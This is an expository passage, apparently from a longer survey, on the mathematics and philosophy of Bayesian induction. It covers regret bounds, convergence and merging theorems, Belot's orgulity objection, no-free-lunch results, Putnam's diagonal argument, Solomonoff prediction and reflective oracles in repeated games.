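The left side is the mixture's cumulative log loss, and the first term on the right is that of $M$. The mixture's regret against $M$ is therefore at most $-\log w(M)$. Sterkenburg presents this bound as an optimality theorem for mixtures. If $w(M) = 1/1000$, the total regret is at most 9.97 bits, however many observations the agent sees.

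Bayes' rule shows when the agent incurs regret. Each observation multiplies model $M$'s weight by $P_M/P_{\text{mix}}$, so the regret against $M$ is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which $M$'s weight has grown. On the alternating coin, the new model's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.12 in the first ten flips, giving a regret of 6.9 bits. After twenty flips, the weight was 0.99 and the regret was 9.95 bits. The regret could barely increase further because a weight cannot exceed 1.

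If some model correctly predicts every observation with certainty, its loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 9.97 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most nine times.

A model outside the class has zero weight, so the bound is infinite, and no prior can include everything, as the impossibility theorems show. Any single bias also has zero weight under a uniform prior over biases, but in that case the regret can be bounded directly. Laplace's rule gives a sequence of $n$ flips with $h$ heads the probability $1/\left((n+1)\binom{n}{h}\right)$. A coin with a fixed bias gives all $\binom{n}{h}$ such sequences the same probability, so each gets at most $1/\binom{n}{h}$. The regret of Laplace's rule against every fixed bias is therefore at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or 9.97 bits after a thousand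 flips and 19.9 after a million. This bound grows with $n$, but slowly enough that the regret per flip tends to zero.

Sterkenburg points out that the mixture's predictions can fail to converge on a sequence where those of some model in the class do. If a model's losses shrink slowly, their sum can still be infinite, and the mixture can then keep making large mistakes, though less and less often.

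### From log loss to errors in the predictions

Now suppose $M$ is the true environment. By the chain rule, the expected regret against $M$ is a sum of KL divergences, one for each step. With natural logarithms, this sum is at most $\ln(1/w)$. Martin and Hong (2018) use the same chain rule for independent data in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions*.

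For coin flips, KL divergence limits the error in the probability itself. If $p_t$ is the true probability of heads at flip $t$ and $q_t$ is the mixture's, Pinsker's inequality makes $(p_t-q_t)^2$ at most half the KL divergence at that flip. Adding up over all flips gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(p_t-q_t)^2\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

For a weight of 1/1000, the right side is 3.45, and the sum on the left covers all future flips. Every flip on which the mixture misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such flips is at most 345. With a weight of one in a million, the limit only doubles, to 691.

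The true number is often far smaller. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and the agent's prior gives a weight of 1/1000 to the model that says so and 999/1000 to a fair coin. The error in the agent's predicted probability of heads exceeds 0.1 only on the first twelve flips, and the squared errors add up to 2.26.

Since the expected sum is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability one if $M$ is true. But the bound doesn't limit how late errors can occur. If two models agree about the first million flips, the agent can only start to tell them apart after that.

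### Predicting well without finding the true model

The agent's predictions can converge to the truth without the agent identifying the true model. Suppose it gives equal weight to a fair coin, which is the truth, and to a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 on the first ten flips and 0.5 after that. If exactly five of the first ten flips are heads, the weights become 0.55 and 0.45. They stay there because the two models make the same predictions for every later flip. Those predictions are exactly right, but the agent never learns which coin it has.

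The lamp example was more troublesome because its two models still made different predictions about an object that might yet appear. An agent that chooses its own observations can keep this kind of wrong belief forever if it never tries the action that would refute it.

### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved in the 1940s that a Bayesian agent should expect to find the truth about anything that its data determine. Nielsen and Stewart state the version that philosophers discuss in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. For any hypothesis about an infinite sequence of observations, the agent's posterior converges, with prior probability one, to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) works with an earlier result by Paul Lévy that covers numerical quantities as well as hypotheses.

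The proof uses the fact that an agent's probability for a hypothesis today equals the expected value, by its own lights, of its probability tomorrow. With probability 1, a bounded quantity with this property cannot keep swinging by a fixed amount forever, so it converges. Since the full sequence of observations determines whether the hypothesis is true, the limit is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

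A coin's bias is the long-run frequency of heads, so the theorem applies to biases too. For any prior over biases, the posterior concentrates around the true bias, unless the true bias belongs to a particular set to which that prior gave probability zero.

That exception covers cases from the previous section. An agent using Laplace's rule is certain that the frequency of heads will converge. When the coin produces blocks of heads and tails that keep doubling in length, the frequency never converges, but the agent continues to assign probability 1 to convergence. Doob's theorem still holds, because the agent gave that sequence probability zero.

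### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two agents, A and B, who see the same data. A's prior is *absolutely continuous* with respect to B's if B gives positive probability to every event to which A gives positive probability. When this condition holds, B's predictions come to agree with A's with probability one by A's prior.

If the true environment takes the place of agent A, B's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Absolute continuity holds if B's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true model some positive weight $w$, because the mixture then gives every event at least $w$ times its probability under the true model.

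Two agents who use Carnap's rule with $\lambda=2$ and $\lambda=100$ satisfy the condition in both directions. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, they assign probabilities of 0.600 and 0.591 to heads on the next flip. After 6,000 heads in 10,000 flips, they assign 0.600 and 0.599.

The condition can also hold in only one direction. For example, suppose one agent uses Laplace's rule and a second uses a mixture that gives weight 999/1000 to Laplace's rule and 1/1000 to the "same or different" model. The first agent is certain that the second will come to agree with it, but the second gives probability 1/1000 to a world in which they never agree, such as one where the coin alternates between heads and tails.

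Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives *strong merging*, in which the agents' largest disagreement over all future events, including those that take infinitely many observations to settle, goes to zero. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later studied *weak merging*, in which the agents only need to agree about the next observation. They used it to show that rational players of an infinitely repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, if equilibrium play is absolutely continuous with respect to the players' beliefs.

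A fair coin shows the difference between weak and strong merging. The probability that Laplace's rule assigns to heads converges to 1/2, so the agent's predictions merge weakly with the truth. But the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 1/2 has probability 1 for a fair coin and probability 0 under the uniform prior. No finite number of flips changes either probability, so strong merging fails completely. This failure does not matter to an agent that only wants to predict the next flip. The example also shows that weak merging can happen without absolute continuity.

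"With probability one" does not specify on which sequences the merging happens. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, answer this question for priors that a computer can calculate and that give every finite sequence positive probability. They use a standard definition of randomness due to Per Martin-Löf. A statistical test is a computable list of sets of sequences, with probabilities of at most 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A sequence fails the test if it lies in every set on the list, and it is random for a given prior if it fails no test.

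A rival prior is close to the agent's own if its expected cumulative regret against the agent's prior, calculated under the agent's prior, never exceeds some fixed bound. By the regret bound, any computable mixture that gives the agent's prior positive weight is close in this sense. Huttegger and colleagues prove that a sequence is random for the agent's prior exactly when, for every close computable rival, the KL divergences between the two priors' next-step predictions have a finite sum along that sequence. If the fixed bound must also be computable, the condition characterizes a weaker notion of randomness, due to Claus-Peter Schnorr.

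Huttegger and colleagues interpret the random sequences as a precise statement of the agent's inductive assumptions. On that reading, the agent can count on agreement with all sufficiently close rivals if and only if the data satisfy those assumptions. The theorem cannot establish whether they do, because that depends on the environment.

### When the truth is in the support and the posterior misses it

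A coin or a die has finitely many unknown chances, and a strong convergence result holds for them. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1990) shows that if the prior for a $k$-sided die puts enough weight on every reasonable set of chances, the posterior concentrates near the observed proportions on every sequence of throws, with no exceptional set of probability zero.

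With infinitely many possible outcomes, the posterior can fail to converge to the truth even when the prior has the truth in its *support*, meaning that it gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small. David Freedman found the first such failures in the 1960s.

For example, an agent observes independent draws of positive whole numbers, where the true chance of drawing $j$ is $1/2^j$. Its model class contains one badly wrong model, the rival, which gives $j$ the chance $3/4^j$, and an infinite list of approximations to the truth. Approximation $k$ is the true distribution cut off after the number $k$ and rescaled. It has prior weight $10^{-4^k}$, and the rival has the weight left over from all the approximations. The truth is in the support of the prior because the approximations get arbitrarily close to it and all have positive weight.

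A hundred draws will usually include a number of 7 or more, which eliminates the first six approximations because they gave such a number probability zero. The next has prior weight $10^{-16{,}384}$, and its likelihood is only about $10^{13}$ times the rival's, far too little to make up for that. More draws widen the gap, because after $n$ draws the surviving approximations have prior weights of roughly $10^{-n^2}$, while the likelihood ratio in their favour grows only like $(4/3)^n$. The posterior therefore converges to the rival with probability one.

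Without the rival, the same agent would have converged to the truth, since the surviving approximations keep improving. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, prove that a rival can also prevent convergence when the prior is of a standard kind. For an unknown distribution on the integers, a "tail-free" prior, which divides the probability among the outcomes in independent stages, leads to the truth. If the agent mixes this prior with a single extra model, the posterior may not converge to the truth. Adding the missing model fixed the problem with the alternating coin, but in an infinite class adding a model can also do harm.

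Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, gave examples that look more like ordinary statistics, in which somebody measures an unknown quantity $\theta$ many times, with errors whose distribution is also unknown. According to the blog post *The second coming of Cauchy*, the prior for $\theta$ is a bell curve and the prior for the errors is a Dirichlet process, the extension of Carnap's rule to infinitely many outcomes, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Each ingredient is standard, yet for some true error distributions the estimate of $\theta$ does not converge to the right value. Diaconis and Freedman comment that the Dirichlet prior can fail "if used too aggressively".

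These examples are consistent with Doob's theorem, because the prior gives the true distribution itself probability zero, so the truth may lie in the exceptional set. If the model has finitely many parameters, one can usually ignore that set, but in an infinite class it can contain distributions that a statistician would take seriously.

Lorraine Schwartz showed in 1965 that convergence is restored if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the prior gives positive weight to the set of models within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The cut-off approximations are never in this set. Each gives probability zero to numbers that will occur, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, even if it looks close in other ways.

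Mixing a small share of the rival, $1/2^k$, into approximation $k$ repairs the example. Each approximation then gives every number some probability, and the KL divergences are finite and shrink to zero as $k$ grows. Even with the same absurd prior weights, the rival's posterior probability becomes negligible after roughly 25,000 draws.

For independent data, Schwartz's condition is enough for a weak form of convergence, in which the posterior concentrates on distributions that give nearly the right averages. Martin and Hong note that it is not a necessary condition and that stronger forms of convergence generally need more. Predictions are easier to get right than posteriors. If $W_\varepsilon$ is the prior weight on models within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then the expected extra log loss per observation over the first $n$ observations is at most

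$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{W_\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon=0$ and the prior contains a grain of truth, this is the earlier bound divided by $n$. It depends only on the prior near the truth, but posterior convergence can also depend on how the prior spreads the rest of its weight.

### Do the theorems justify confidence?

Subjective Bayesians have used these theorems since the 1950s to answer the objection that their priors are arbitrary. Zaffora Blando argues that an agent with coherent beliefs cannot be a sceptic about learning from experience, since it is certain that it will learn. But this certainty comes from the agent's own prior, and nothing outside the agent guarantees success. The philosopher Brian Skyrms thought it pointless for the agent to worry that the real sequence might lie in the exceptional set, because "The measure in question is your degree of belief."

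Gordon Belot argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that the convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesianism because they make this certainty, which he considers a kind of arrogance, mandatory. In a passage that Zaffora Blando quotes, he objects that an agent has to rule out being misled forever, even if it knows of many sequences that would mislead it forever.

His complaint concerns hypotheses that no finite amount of data can settle. Suppose an agent gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to the hypothesis that heads will eventually stop. Under the second hypothesis, the last head comes at flip $k$ with probability $1/2^k$, and the flips before it are fair. A head at flip 10 leaves this hypothesis with a probability of 0.003. Sixteen tails then raise it to 0.99. A head at flip 27 cuts it to less than one in ten million, and 33 more tails bring it back to 0.99. The next head comes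 at flip 61. If the pattern continues, heads never stop, so the hypothesis is false, yet the agent keeps returning to 0.99 confidence in it.

The agent gives this sequence probability zero. But a sequence that fools it can start with any finite string of flips, so the flips it has seen never rule out such a sequence. Belot makes this precise with topology. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if every finite string can be extended to one that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is *meager* if countably many nowhere dense sets cover it, and the complement of a meager set counts as topologically typical. If finite data can always change the agent's mind in this way, the set of sequences that fool it is typical, even though the agent gives that set probability zero.

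How much this matters depends on whether topological typicality should guide belief. The sequences in which the frequency of heads converges to 1/2 form a meager set, so anyone who had to give typical sets positive probability could never believe that a coin was fair. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues call such requirements self-defeating because they force extreme beliefs about long-run frequencies. Their own standard of modesty, based on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, is that scientists should be ready to resolve their disputes with shared evidence.

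Nielsen and Stewart agree about the coin but think this reply misses Belot's point. They read Belot as arguing only that it is *permissible* to doubt one's own convergence, not that it is required. Standard Bayesianism always forbids such doubt, so a single reasonable example of it would be an objection.

Other replies question the framework. Huttegger, as Zaffora Blando reports, would avoid distinguishing events that only infinitely many observations could tell apart, and Brian Weatherson would represent an agent's opinion by a set of probabilities instead of one. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with the view that topology is irrelevant here, and say that Belot's side still has to explain when confidence ought to follow typicality. The lack of such an explanation seems the weakest part of Belot's case. Bayesian agents do have the long-run certainty he objects to, but the topological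 argument alone gives them no reason to expect the sequences that would mislead them.

Zaffora Blando finds that the extent of the conflict depends on how complex the hypotheses are. For hypotheses close enough to being decidable by finite data, success is typical in both senses. With "a head will occur at some point", for example, learning can fail only on the sequence of endless tails. But for every sufficiently complex class of hypotheses, there are problems on which failure is topologically typical.

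### What countable additivity contributes

Adam Elga replied to Belot by giving up *countable additivity*, the axiom that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti rejected this axiom because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. The tickets' probabilities would have to be equal and sum to 1, but equal probabilities over infinitely many tickets sum to either zero or infinity. With only finite additivity, each ticket can have probability zero even though some ticket is certain to win.

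Such a lottery can stop an agent from learning. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to endless tails and 1/2 to a head appearing at some point. If it expects the first head, given that one appears, at flip $k$ with probability $1/2^k$, in keeping with countable additivity, then ten tails reduce its probability that a head will ever appear to about 0.001. If it instead treats the position of the first head as a fair lottery over all flips, any finite run of tails rules out only positions with total probability zero, so its probability that a head will appear is still 1/2 after a million tails. If no head ever comes, the agent never finds out. It gave that outcome probability 1/2 from the start, so it does doubt that its beliefs will converge to the truth.

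Elga found a prior without countable additivity that gives positive probability to a typical set of failures. Nielsen and Stewart prove that any assignment of probabilities to finite sequences has an extension, only finitely additive, that gives probability 1 to every topologically typical set. This extended prior agrees with the ordinary countably additive one about every finite sequence, so agents with the two priors would always make the same next-step predictions. An agent with the extended prior is therefore modest only in its opinions about infinite sequences, and it is hard to see how that would help it avoid a mistake.

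*Deceptive Credences* (2021) raises the sharper objection that, without countable additivity, an agent can have a positive probability of approaching certainty in something false. It calls such beliefs deceptive, argues that the priors in Elga's and in Nielsen and Stewart's replies support them, and finds it at least problematic to call them modest.

Convergence to the truth does not require countable additivity, as Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) prove in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*. Their prior over infinite sequences of coin flips gives probability 3/4 to the event that exactly one head ever appears, but the probabilities of a single head at flip 1, flip 2 and so on add up to only 1/4, which violates countable additivity. Yet for every hypothesis, the agent's posterior converges to the truth with probability one.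 After any finite data, its posterior for a hypothesis equals the one a countably additive prior would give to the same hypothesis, or to that hypothesis with the all-tails sequence added or removed.

Khan and colleagues also correct an earlier theorem by Michael Nielsen about a stronger kind of convergence, called almost uniform. For each level of accuracy, there must be a time by which the posterior has reached it on all sequences outside an event of some small probability. In 2021 Nielsen claimed that this convergence holds if and only if events decided by finite data can approximate every event and countable additivity holds for the time at which a posterior first crosses a given threshold.

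Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In Nielsen's proof, the event to set aside depends on the level of accuracy, whereas the definition needs one event that works for every level. Combining the separate events means taking an infinite union, and finite additivity does not limit the union's probability.

Countable additivity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for convergence with probability one, and Khan and colleagues leave open which condition is both sufficient and necessary. An agent that gives up the axiom can doubt that it will converge, but does not have to. Nielsen and Stewart read Belot's argument as requiring only that such doubt be permitted.

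## Impossibility theorems: why no prior can learn everything

The convergence theorems help an agent only in environments to which its prior gave enough weight, and no prior gives enough weight to every environment. If the agent's predictions have to be computable, no prior gives enough weight even to every sequence that a computer program could produce.

### Counting every history equally

Suppose you eat a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and try to predict whether it will be tasty. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses this example to explain results that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Each bowl is either tasty or not, so there are eight possible histories. A prediction rule consists of a guess for each of the seven records you might have when you wake up (nothing yet, one tasty bowl, one bad bowl,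 and so on), so there are $2^7 = 128$ rules. Each rule gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is right half the time.

The reason is that, whatever the record so far, the next bowl is tasty in half of the remaining histories and bad in the other half. After two tasty mornings only two histories remain, and each guess is right in one of them. The same argument applies to classification. If bowls differ in temperature, colour and smell, there are eight kinds, and someone who has tried six of them can label the other two in four ways. Any labelling they choose gets both kinds right in one of the four possible worlds, only one right in two worlds, and neither right in the remaining world.

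Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that best predicts held-back data, would then be no more justified than choosing the method that predicts it worst.

But counting histories equally means giving each of them probability 1/8, which is the fair-coin prior from the urn, under which no draw helps predict another. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this just defines a universe in which learning is impossible. With the unknown-chance prior, the two uniform histories get probability 1/4 each and the other six get 1/12 each. A rule that guesses a repeat of the previous outcome is then wrong 39% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule that guesses the opposite.

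The tie also depends on measuring loss by the number of errors. Under log loss, the fair-coin agent loses 3 bits in every history, while Laplace's rule loses 2 bits in two of them and 3.58 bits in the other six, an average of 3.19. So when the data are pure noise, an agent that tries to learn does slightly worse on average than one that doesn't.

Wolpert knew that the real distribution of learning problems might not be uniform. He replied that anyone who assumes a different distribution has to justify it, and that if we average over all distributions, all learning algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that an average over distributions needs weights too, and that Wolpert never justified his. This seems right. The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows from the prior it assumes.

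A weaker result holds without any weighting. For any rule that turns data alone into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. Belot has proved versions of this for computable predictors of binary sequences. For every such predictor, another succeeds in all the same cases and more, so none is best. Every such predictor also has an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the original fails.

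Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this doesn't count against Bayes' rule itself, because the rule takes both data and a prior as inputs, and the theorem applies only once someone supplies the prior. We can reasonably expect Bayes' rule to do well relative to whatever model class we give it, and results such as the regret bound show that it does. "Anti-Bayesian" learning, which would pick the prediction that is worst according to the posterior, has no such guarantee. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that a method can be justified relative to a model class, even though no model class has an absolute justification.

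Such a guarantee leaves the choice of model class open. David Hume thought all induction relied on the uniformity of nature. Sober argued that Hume had confused this with a weaker claim, that every induction relies on some assumption, which may differ from one induction to another. We can therefore defend the choice of a class case by case, using what we know about urns or emeralds, though each defence will rest on earlier inductions with their own assumptions.

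### Putnam's diagonal argument

A weaker goal is to learn only the sequences that have a pattern, and a generous definition of "pattern" is computability. A sequence is *computable* if a program can print it term by term, and a predictor is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can eventually detect every computable pattern. He was criticising Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be aiming at something like such a predictor.

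The proof is a recipe for building a sequence that defeats a given predictor:

1. Run the predictor on the flips so far to get its probability of heads.
2. If this is below 1/2, make the next flip heads. Otherwise make it tails.
3. Add that flip to the record and go back to step 1.

Here is the recipe applied to Laplace's rule.

| Record so far | Probability of heads | Next flip | Log loss in bits |
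|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | T | 1 |
| T | 1/3 | H | 1.58 |
| TH | 1/2 | T | 1 |
| THT | 2/5 | H | 1.32 |
| THTH | 1/2 | T | 1 |
| THTHT | 3/7 | H | 1.22 |

For Laplace's rule, the recipe produces the alternating coin, which the rule can never learn. The second model introduced earlier, which predicts whether each flip will match the last, solves that problem. But if an agent gives the two models equal weight, the recipe produces a sequence that begins THHTT and continues in pairs forever. The agent's probabilities of heads for the first five flips are 1/2, 5/12, 2/5, 11/20 and 5/9. A third model, which compares each flip with the one two places back, would learn the pairs, but the recipe produces another diagonal sequence for the agent with three models.

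This construction works against any computable predictor. The predictor never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit on every flip. The sequence is computable because the construction uses only the predictor's program, so another program could predict every flip with certainty and lose nothing. If the agent's prior had given that program a positive weight $w$, the regret bound would limit the total loss to $-\log_2 w$ bits. But the loss grows without limit, so the weight must be zero. Every computable prior therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

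(A program that can only approximate the probabilities may be unable to tell whether one of them is exactly 1/2. It can still calculate them to within 0.01 and always choose an outcome with probability of at most 0.51, which is enough for the argument.)

If we drop the requirement that the predictor be computable, a universal predictor is easy to define. There are only countably many programs, so a mixture can give positive weight to every computable environment, that is, every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. The mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities in each of these environments. Sterkenburg notes that this still assumes the environment is computable, and reports a joking remark by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, as far as he knows, isn't under the same computational limits as statisticians.

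The regret bound doesn't need that assumption. Wherever the data came from, this mixture would lose at most a constant more than any given computable predictor. That would be a good reason to use the mixture if anyone could, but by Putnam's argument no program can compute its predictions. In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2024) considers an account of rationality unsatisfactory if it requires finite agents to do something uncomputable.

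### Solomonoff's mixture

A program cannot calculate the mixture because it cannot list the computable environments. Some programs never produce the next probability, and no general procedure can identify them in advance. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed several ways around this, including leaving the faulty programs in the mixture, and Leonid Levin made that idea rigorous a few years later.

Take a universal computer $U$, which can run any program, and let it read its program bit by bit from the tosses of a fair coin. It writes output as it goes along and cannot erase any. The Solomonoff prior of a finite sequence $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

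$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{\rho} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}.$$

The sum covers every program $\rho$ that makes $U$ print $x$, except those that extend a shorter program that already does so, and $\ell(\rho)$ is the length of $\rho$ in bits. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program about a millionth, so sequences with short programs get most of the probability.

Some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing anything else. The probability of $x$ can therefore exceed the combined probability of $x$ followed by heads and $x$ followed by tails. A function that may lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*. The Solomonoff prior is also *semi-computable*, meaning a program can approximate it from below. It runs more and more candidate programs for longer and longer, and adds $2^{-\ell}$ for each one of length $\ell$ that prints $x$. The total never decreases, but there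 is no general way to compute how much it will still grow.

A program can list all the semi-computable semimeasures, since it no longer has to exclude the faulty ones. It can also approximate a mixture of everything on the list from below, by gradually improving its approximation of each component and adding more components. So the mixture is semi-computable and appears on the list. For each item on the list, the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the item gives it. Putnam's argument shows that a mixture this general over the computable environments cannot itself be computable.

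The difficulty returns when the agent tries to predict. The probability that the next flip is heads is the probability of $x$ followed by heads, divided by the probability of $x$. The approximations to these two probabilities only ever rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose that after an hour the approximations are 0.10 and 0.16, which makes the prediction 0.63. Then the computer finds programs that continue with tails, the second number rises to 0.25, and the prediction falls to 0.40. Later the numbers reach 0.20 and 0.35, and the prediction rises to 0.57. The predictions are therefore only *limit-computable*. The guesses converge, but the agent never knows how close it is, and a later guess may be worse than an earlier one.

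Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method can approximate these predictions from below, a result first due to Jan Leike and Hutter. If a method could, we could build a sequence by writing heads until the approximation showed that the probability of another head had passed 1/2, then writing a tail, and repeating this forever. Each run of heads would end, because continuing with heads forever would give a computable sequence, and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The sequence we built would also be computable, but the predictor would have favoured heads before every tail, so it would never learn the sequence, which contradicts its universal reliability.

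Accepting limit-computable predictors as legitimate doesn't help either. A mixture over all of them is not limit-computable, by Putnam's original argument applied one level up, and the same problem arises at every higher level of the standard hierarchy.

### Which machine, and is simplicity doing anything?

The Solomonoff prior also depends on the machine $U$. Neth (*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, 2022) considers a sequence that starts with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by endless ones, so the prior favours another zero. But one can design a universal machine for which the second program is shorter, just as one can design a language in which "grue" is simpler than "green".

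Any universal machine can simulate any other by putting a fixed piece of translating code in front of the program. If that code is 100 bits long, the first machine's prior gives every sequence at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that the second machine's prior gives it, so its total regret relative to the second is at most 100 bits. This difference hardly matters over a million flips, but it can determine the predictions over the first fifty, and some machines need translating code a million bits long. Sterkenburg points out that, for a given finite sequence, the ratio between the probabilities from two machines can take any value.

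Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's predictor works, though many writers see its definition as support for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. Replacing the fair coin that supplies the program with a biased one gives exactly the same set of priors, if suitable universal machines are used. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a program of ten heads has probability 0.35 and a program of five tails has probability 0.00001, so the longer program is far more probable. Mixing the semi-computable semimeasures directly, with any computable positive weights, also gives the same set. The predictor is reliable because it gives every one of these semimeasures some weight, no matter which get the most.

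A weak form of Occam's razor still holds. If a prior gives positive weight to infinitely many hypotheses, all but finitely many of those weights must be tiny for the total to be 1, so the prior has to favour some hypotheses over almost all the others. But the mathematics doesn't determine which ones, and a prior that ranks grue above green would meet this requirement equally well.

### The defenders' replies and Neth's dilemma

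Defenders of Solomonoff's approach respond to the problem of choosing a machine by pointing out that all Solomonoff priors give weight to one another. Their predictions therefore merge with probability one, by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, and converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment. The defenders' reply on computability is that we can approximate the ideal by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time, and do better as computers get faster. Solomonoff himself called it "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems".

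Neth argues that the two replies are incompatible. A usable approximation is a computable prior, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, and then the merging theorem does not apply to them. Nielsen and Stewart proved that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other excludes, it also gives positive probability to *polarization*, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. One could accept only approximations that are sure to merge, but they would all have to exclude some computable sequence in advance, and Solomonoff prediction was meant to avoid such assumptions.

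The dilemma refutes the claim that a computable version of Solomonoff's predictor could be universal. It is less clear how much disagreement to expect in practice. Polarization is a failure of strong merging, and two agents can polarize while their predictions for the next flip still merge, as with Laplace's rule and a fair coin. But on the alternating coin, an agent with the "same or different" model and an agent without it disagree about every flip. Neth's argument shows that nothing rules out disagreement of this second kind, but it gives little indication of how common it is.

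Sterkenburg worries instead that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is almost empty. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit under which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. We therefore can't say which of two practical methods is closer to the ideal unless we first choose a machine, and choosing a machine means choosing an inductive bias.

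### When the environment contains other learners

In a game, the environment includes opponents who may be trying to make a particular predictor fail, which is what Putnam's sequence is built to do. The sequence may look like a trick because ordinary environments are not built this way.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about Nash equilibrium applies if each player's prior gives some weight to the others' actual strategies, but this condition is harder to meet than it looks. Each player plays a best reply to its own beliefs, so every other player's prior has to give some weight to that best reply. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

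Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies that contains a best response to any prior over the class. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses every round whether to cooperate or defect. Strategy $\pi_t$ cooperates until round $t$ or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Strategy $\pi_\infty$ has no deadline and defects only after the opponent does. Whatever its prior over these strategies, a player does best to cooperate until the opponent's deadline seems close enough and then defect for good, which is again a strategy in the class. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or both defecting after some round.

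If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the class may no longer contain the best reply. A player who thinks the opponent may be forgiving can have a reason to try cooperating again after a spell of defection, but no strategy in the class resumes cooperation before the opponent does.

Matching pennies shows that some classes cannot be repaired by adding more strategies of the same kind. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match while player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players care only about the current round, neither randomises, and each gives the other's strategy some prior weight. The regret bound then implies that each will eventually predict the other's next move with near certainty and choose the winning reply. But they can't both win the same round, so the assumptions contradict each other.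 Randomising would remove the contradiction, but Bayesian decision theory never gives a player a reason to randomise, because the player should choose whichever move looks better, and if the two look equally good either will do.

John Nachbar proved general impossibility results for repeated games in 1997 and 2005. Roughly, if the players can learn to predict a sufficiently varied set of strategies, their own best replies fall outside that set. Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a related result in 2001. According to Leike and colleagues, these results identify properties that no class with a grain of truth can have together, so a large class that lacks one of those properties may still have a grain of truth.

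### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found such a class with the help of a *reflective oracle*. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions beyond the reach of ordinary programs. This one takes a program, an input and a number $p$, and says whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program may itself consult the oracle. The answer must be "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. (It also has some freedom when the program might never produce an output.)

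The random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, so "yes" would be wrong. Always answering "no" fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case where random answers are allowed. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that a single oracle can satisfy these conditions for all programs.

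The class consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can compute, which includes all ordinary computable strategies. A mixture over the class belongs to the class, and so does a best reply to it. If the two available moves $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have expected values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1, the player constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1}{2}$$

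and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. If $\alpha$ is better the answer is "yes", and if $\beta$ is better it is "no". If they are equally good, the oracle's possibly random answer makes the choice. This is how players in matching pennies can come to randomise without having a reason to.

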